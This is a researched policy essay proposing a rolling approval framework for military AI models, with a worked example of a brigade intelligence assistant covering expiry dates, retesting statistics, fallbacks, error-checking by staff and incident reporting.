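Built-in guidance is the hardest of the three to defeat by jamming, but it relies most on decisions made before the mission. If a commander learns after launch that a listed naval building is now a school, the drone will still follow the old intent. Annett and Giordano accept that responsibility would extend to the people who design and configure the system. This would preserve human authority only if an identified officer approved the weights for each mission and understood what they make the system do. Annett and Giordano don't explain how an officer without training in the mathematics could judge that.

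## What a rolling framework would contain, with one worked entry

The rolling framework below draws together the rules, disputes and proposals in this field. It is not an existing policy, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Each entry covers one version of a model doing one task for one kind of unit. *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief by a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, argues for approvals this narrow. It calls for statistical scores on a specific mission and rejects any blanket approval for government use.

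### The components of an entry

Most of the ten components come from military rules and cases. The warning indicators come from the safety frameworks that AI developers publish, and the expiry date draws on a Pentagon memorandum about defences against drones.

| Component | What the entry records | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and forbidden uses | Tasks the model may and may not do | CSET's advice to limit the context of use |
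| Risk owner | The person who accepts the remaining risk | MIL-STD-882E and named responsibility in JSP 936 |
| Decisions reserved to people | Steps a person must take, and the time and evidence needed | Directive 3000.09, and the unassigned checks before the Minab strike |
| Verified model identity | The approved files and the proof that the server loaded them | Model signing and attestation |
| Test evidence | Results for the model and the staff together | NSPM-11 and the experiments on automation bias |
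| Fallback | The next method, and when to switch to it | PACE plans |
| Warning indicators | Measurements, thresholds and the required response | AI developers' safety frameworks |
| Expiry date | The day the approval lapses | Time-limited approvals in the counter-drone memorandum |
| Events that reopen approval | Changes in model, data, use or threat | The same memorandum, and JSP 936's rules on new assessments |
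| Incident reporting | Who must hear of a failure, and how soon | The Senate's proposed repository, and the false report about a Chinese ship |

The components depend on each other. An expiry date has little effect if the unit has no fallback, because the commander will renew the approval. Test evidence also has to come from realistic conditions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends testing AI on data similar to what it would process in deployment, with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. The proposal concerns nuclear command systems, but it is also relevant to a brigade headquarters, where night-shift staff work tired too.

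### How approvals expire and reopen

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approval of counter-drone systems, such as the jammers and weapons that protect bases. It doesn't cover language models, but it addresses a similar problem, which is that the threat changes faster than officials can complete the paperwork. When tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals so that operators can use a system while others finish the documentation, according to ExecutiveGov. Officials must also use relevant test results and approvals from other services. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that a joint task force will keep a shared store of hazard assessments and approved safeguards.

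The most useful rule for a rolling framework limits repeated reviews. Once a service has reviewed the safety of a counter-drone weapon, it may review the same setup for the same use again only if a material change has introduced a new risk, according to a Pentagon announcement that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Renewal therefore takes little work when nothing has changed. But a frontier model changes every few months, while a jammer may keep the same configuration for years, so the exception would apply to most renewals for frontier models. The announcement doesn't define a material change.

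The memorandum also makes approval easier than rejection. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and under a corrected copy dated 5 November, officials are to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). (The corrections concerned which lawyers handle the reviews.) Making approval easier is reasonable when drones are flying over a base and waiting is obviously dangerous. For an intelligence assistant, officials should have to sign an explanation whether they approve or reject a request.

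The Pentagon already has a form of rolling approval for software, called continuous authorization. The Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022) admits that under the ordinary process the department obtained authorizations but fell short in monitoring risk afterwards. A continuous authorization has no expiry date and lasts as long as live monitoring shows that security is good enough. The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* describes how it can end:

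1. A measurement crosses an approved threshold and triggers an alert.
2. Security staff investigate and fix the problem if they can.
3. If it is outside the agreed limits, they may start a review.
4. The department's chief information security officer decides whether to revoke the continuous authorization.
5. If the previous authorizing official agrees, the system goes back to its ordinary authorization.

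The last step lets a program lose the privilege without going offline. A framework for models could do the same by giving each entry a narrower approval to return to.

The lack of an expiry date is harder to copy because it relies on failures showing up on a dashboard. Software can detect an intruder or an unpatched program, but it can't reliably detect an invented fact in a fluent summary, so people have to check samples to know the error rate. An expiry date forces somebody to examine the evidence even when the dashboard shows no failures.

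AI developers' frameworks pair a key risk indicator, which measures the level of a risk, with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. For example, if more than 1 in 100 checked summaries written by a model contains an unsupported claim, the staff might have to show that they catch nine in ten planted errors, or stop using the model.

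Developers have applied this idea poorly. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. Developers revise these documents often, so some scores will be out of date. A military framework should use the paired indicators but put a number in each.

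### What counts as a material change

A force needs a default for judging quickly whether a change is material, meaning that earlier test evidence is no longer sufficient. It could treat any change to the weights, standing instructions, filters, tools or data sources as material until a comparison test shows otherwise. The same default could cover a new form of enemy deception, the loss of half the staff who check the output, and a new use, such as letting summaries help compile a target list. The official who rules that a change is not material should not be the one who wants the update.

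The expiry period should depend on the stakes. A brigade with 20 entries that all expired after 90 days would face about 81 renewals a year, or one every four or five days. If the 15 least dangerous entries lasted a year and the other five expired after 90 days, there would be about 35 renewals, and officials would be more likely to read the files.

### What retesting costs

The 3/*n* rule for judging trials without a failure is an approximation. The exact calculation starts from the chance that a model with a true error rate of *e* makes no errors in *n* independent trials, which is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, that chance must be at most 5 percent, which requires

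*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *e*).

| Error rate to rule out | Trials without an error, one mission type | Twenty mission types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 299 | 5,980 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 59,900 |

These totals are for one version of one model. If a person needs ten minutes to mark each answer, 5,980 trials take about 1,000 hours. With eight suppliers each releasing four versions a year, the Pentagon would need about 18 people marking full time to meet the 1 percent standard, and about 180 to meet the 0.1 percent standard. A department of 3 million people can afford the 1 percent standard, but it can probably afford the 0.1 percent standard only for a few tasks, or where software can do the marking.

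The trials must also be independent and representative. If all 299 summaries draw on the same week of fighting, a model that misreads one unit's abbreviation may fail many of them or none. Testing the model on clean reports from an exercise gives little evidence of how it will handle half-received messages from a battle.

A rule that allows no errors will also reject many good models. A model with a true error rate of 0.1 percent, ten times better than the 1 percent standard, has a 26 percent chance of making at least one error in 299 trials. If testers run 473 trials and allow one error, they get the same 95 percent confidence and reject that model only about 8 percent of the time. But they have to choose the plan before testing starts. If they start with 299 trials, see one error and then add 174 more, the chance of passing a model with a 1 percent error rate rises from 5 percent to nearly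 8 percent.

A model tested on many tasks can pass some by luck. If its error rate were exactly 1 percent on all twenty mission types, it would still pass one of the twenty tests, on average. Testers should therefore use new reports to retest the model on the most dangerous tasks.

### When earlier evidence still counts

If a second brigade uses the same files for the same task on similar reports, it can rely on the first brigade's tests of the model. It still has to test its own staff, who may be busier or less experienced. To make such transfers easier, Courtney proposes that every model shared between services come with a bill of materials that includes its data records, the results of security attacks on it and the government's rights to use it.

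If only the hardware changes, a test that doesn't require anyone to mark summaries may be enough. Suppose engineers move an approved model to new processors and fix its settings so that its answers are repeatable. They run 299 representative reports on both machines, and software confirms that every answer is identical. This shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the machines' answers differ less than 1 percent of the time. If the earlier tests showed an error rate below 1 percent, the rate on the new machine is below 2 percent, with at least 90 percent confidence.

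A new version of a language model will usually word its answers differently, so this shortcut won't work. The testers can reuse their reports and marking rules if the supplier hasn't seen them, but not the old score. If the enemy starts planting false reports, the results on genuine reports remain valid, but the testers need more trials with planted ones.

### An entry for a brigade's intelligence assistant

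Suppose a brigade headquarters wants an assistant that reads intelligence reports and writes about 40 summaries a day. The versions of ChatGPT and Grok that joined GenAI.mil in August would be unsuitable, because the Pentagon accredited them to handle controlled unclassified information, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. Most of the brigade's reports are secret, so the assistant has to run on a classified network. All the values in this entry are invented:

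| Component | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Summarise reports the brigade already holds, with a link from each sentence to its source |
| Forbidden uses | Nominate targets; identify nuclear, chemical or biological material; write formal intelligence reports |
| Risk owner | The brigade commander, by name; the deputy commander in the commander's absence |
| Decisions reserved to people | An intelligence officer checks each summary against its sources, with at least ten minutes to do so, and releases it; nobody orders the use of force without reading the source reports |
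| Verified model identity | Approved manifest hash; attestation at each start; hash logged with every summary |
| Test evidence | No serious error in 299 trials; staff on a night shift caught 24 of 30 planted errors |
| Fallback | After two minutes without an answer, the small model on the brigade's server; after that, staff read the most urgent reports first; unannounced practice every month |
| Warning indicators | An officer outside the shift rechecks 20 random summaries a week; one serious error means a second reader for every summary, and two mean suspension |
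| Expiry date | 90 days after approval; the commander may extend it once, by 14 days, if the brigade is out of contact |
| Events that reopen approval | Any change to the model, instructions, filters or data sources; a new use; evidence of planted reports; loss of half the reviewers; a false summary that reaches its readers |
| Incident reporting | To division and a shared register within 24 hours; first assessment of the cause within 72 hours |

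A serious error is a claim that no source supports, or the omission of a reported threat to the brigade. The reporting times follow a Pentagon memorandum that gives the department's cybersecurity teams at most 72 hours to triage an incident and 24 hours to report it, according to *DOW CIO Issues Memo on Cybersecurity Service Provider Certification Requirements* (Edwards, 2026).

Two of the numbers are less reassuring than they look because they rely on small samples. Catching 24 of 30 planted errors is a rate of 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61 to 92 percent. If the assistant's error rate rose to 5 percent, the weekly check of 20 summaries would have a 64 percent chance of including at least one error. At an error rate of 1 percent, the chance would be only 18 percent. The indicator would therefore reveal a sharp rise in errors within a week or two but could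 miss a gradual one for months.

### The supplier issues a new version

On day 40 a new version reaches the government cloud. Its files have a different hash, so the server keeps running the approved version, as the contract allows. A central test office has decided beforehand to run 473 trials and allow one serious error. Two people mark the results in about a week, and the new version passes with one serious error.

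The brigade's staff then try the new version in an exercise. They catch 15 of 30 planted errors, compared with 24 before, perhaps because the new summaries read more smoothly. If both versions made a serious error in 1 percent of summaries, the share that reached readers with one would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 percent, so the model and staff together would perform worse even though the new version passed.

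On day 50 the commander gives the new version an interim approval for 30 days, on condition that a second officer also checks every summary against its sources. If the two officers work independently and each catches half the errors, the share falls to 0.25 percent, close to the old level. The second check adds at least 40 checks a day, or nearly seven hours of an officer's time. The commander could reasonably decide that the new version isn't worth the extra time and keep the old one until its approval expires on day 90.

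### The link is jammed

On day 60 the enemy jams the link to the cloud. After two minutes the staff switch to the small local model, which has its own entry. That entry allows the model to summarize only single reports, because in tests it confused similar units when it combined several. The staff must combine the summaries themselves, so they deal with the urgent reports first and leave the rest.

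The jamming lasts nine days, and the local model's approval is due to expire on the fourth day. The commander uses the 14-day extension, which is available only if no warning indicator has crossed its threshold. The extension prevents the jamming from shutting down the local model too, but still limits how long a faulty version can run.

When the link returns on day 69, the staff check whether headquarters has withdrawn either model. They send any incidents they recorded while out of contact. The cloud server has to attest its files again before the brigade uses it again, since somebody may have changed them during those nine days.

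### A false report is found

On day 75, a company commander preparing to drive through a village asks which patrol saw the enemy leave. No patrol did, because the assistant had added the claim and both officers had missed it. The intelligence officer suspends the model, stops the move, and uses the distribution log to warn everyone who received the summary. Division gets a report that evening with the model's hash, so other units on the same version can check their summaries.

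By then the new version has written about 640 summaries. The one known error is only 0.16 percent of them, but there are probably others. If each officer catches half the errors, one in four gets past both, so an error that reached a reader suggests about four in total, three of which the officers should have caught and logged. If they logged about three, the checks are probably working about as well as expected, but if they logged none, they may have been signing without reading the sources. One case is too few to settle this, so the brigade plants more errors and counts again. Meanwhile it goes back to the old version, which is approved for another 15 days.

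The cause might instead be a report, planted by the enemy, that its troops had left. The assistant would have summarised it faithfully, and an older or better model might have done the same. The threat would then be what had changed. The brigade would need a rule requiring two independent sources for any claim that a place is clear, and the testers would add planted reports to their trials.

### Whether the process is too slow

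The Pentagon announced on 9 February that it would add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*) and launched it 203 days later, on 31 August. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that months of security testing came first. The 203 days also include contracts and technical integration, but they show that a single approval for unclassified work can already take far longer than Hegseth's 30 days. Critics could fairly object that a framework that repeats approvals would only add to the delay.

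The old version stays in use during the retest, so a delay deprives the force only of the new version's improvements, unless the old one has a dangerous flaw or the supplier has withdrawn it. Low-risk uses also need far less testing. Courtney proposes a 72-hour automated check for office chatbots, a 15-day review for tools such as intelligence aids when another service has already certified them, and a full assurance case (a structured argument backed by test evidence) for targeting and weapons. He would also return authority to the individual services if the joint board missed its own deadlines during its first 18 months. Nobody has tried this scheme. The brigade's assistant would fit the middle tier, and a week of marking fits within its 15 days. A targeting model that had to meet a 0.1 percent standard probably couldn't meet the 30-day target without many more testers, so the objection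 still holds for that use.

### Whether it becomes paperwork

The Pentagon's experience supports this worry. When the Department of War announced a replacement for its cybersecurity risk framework, it described the old one as "overly reliant on static checklists and manual processes". Automation may not help as much as officials hope. Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that the department is piloting AI agents that do some authorization work, and Stanley suggested that generative AI could take over many compliance tasks that now require people to type masses of pages. That could free testers for real trials, but it could also produce long files that one model writes, another summarises and a busy officer signs without reading closely.

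The best protection is to have the system enforce as many fields as possible automatically. A server that refuses an unapproved hash, or stops on the expiry date, works whether or not anyone reads the entry. Other fields need a demonstration. The criteria for continuous authorization require a yearly penetration test by a qualified outside party and evidence that the team has tested its continuity plan. A framework for models could likewise require a timed switch to the fallback and a count of the planted errors that staff caught. Headquarters could also look at renewal outcomes and, if a brigade renewed all 35 of its approvals in a year without changing any conditions, check whether anybody read them. These measures can show that officers have stopped checking, though they can't make a tired officer check carefully.

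### Whether outsiders can check classified evidence

Test results on secret reports will also be secret, so journalists, academics and most of the public won't see them, but cleared inspectors can. In January 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) published a redacted report on the defence of bases against drones, for which its staff had visited ten installations and interviewed officials from 31 defence organisations. They found "unclear and inconsistent policies" that left important bases exposed, according to Air University's *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months With Accelerated Delivery*, and the counter-drone task force helped to clarify the policy. The inspector general closed one of the recommendations on 24 February. In April the office opened another inquiry, *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (Department of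 War Office of Inspector General, 2026), into how far the services had followed the task force's policy on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems.

This is decent evidence that internal inspectors can get a policy changed without publishing secrets. But it concerns drone defences, and the military itself reported the improvement. Inspecting AI models would also require people who can judge a test plan, and the Pentagon is already short of them. The public could still learn something from annual counts of approvals granted, refused, extended and allowed to lapse, and of incidents by severity. An enemy could learn little about any one brigade from totals for a whole service. But a service that records few incidents may be either careful or bad at noticing them.
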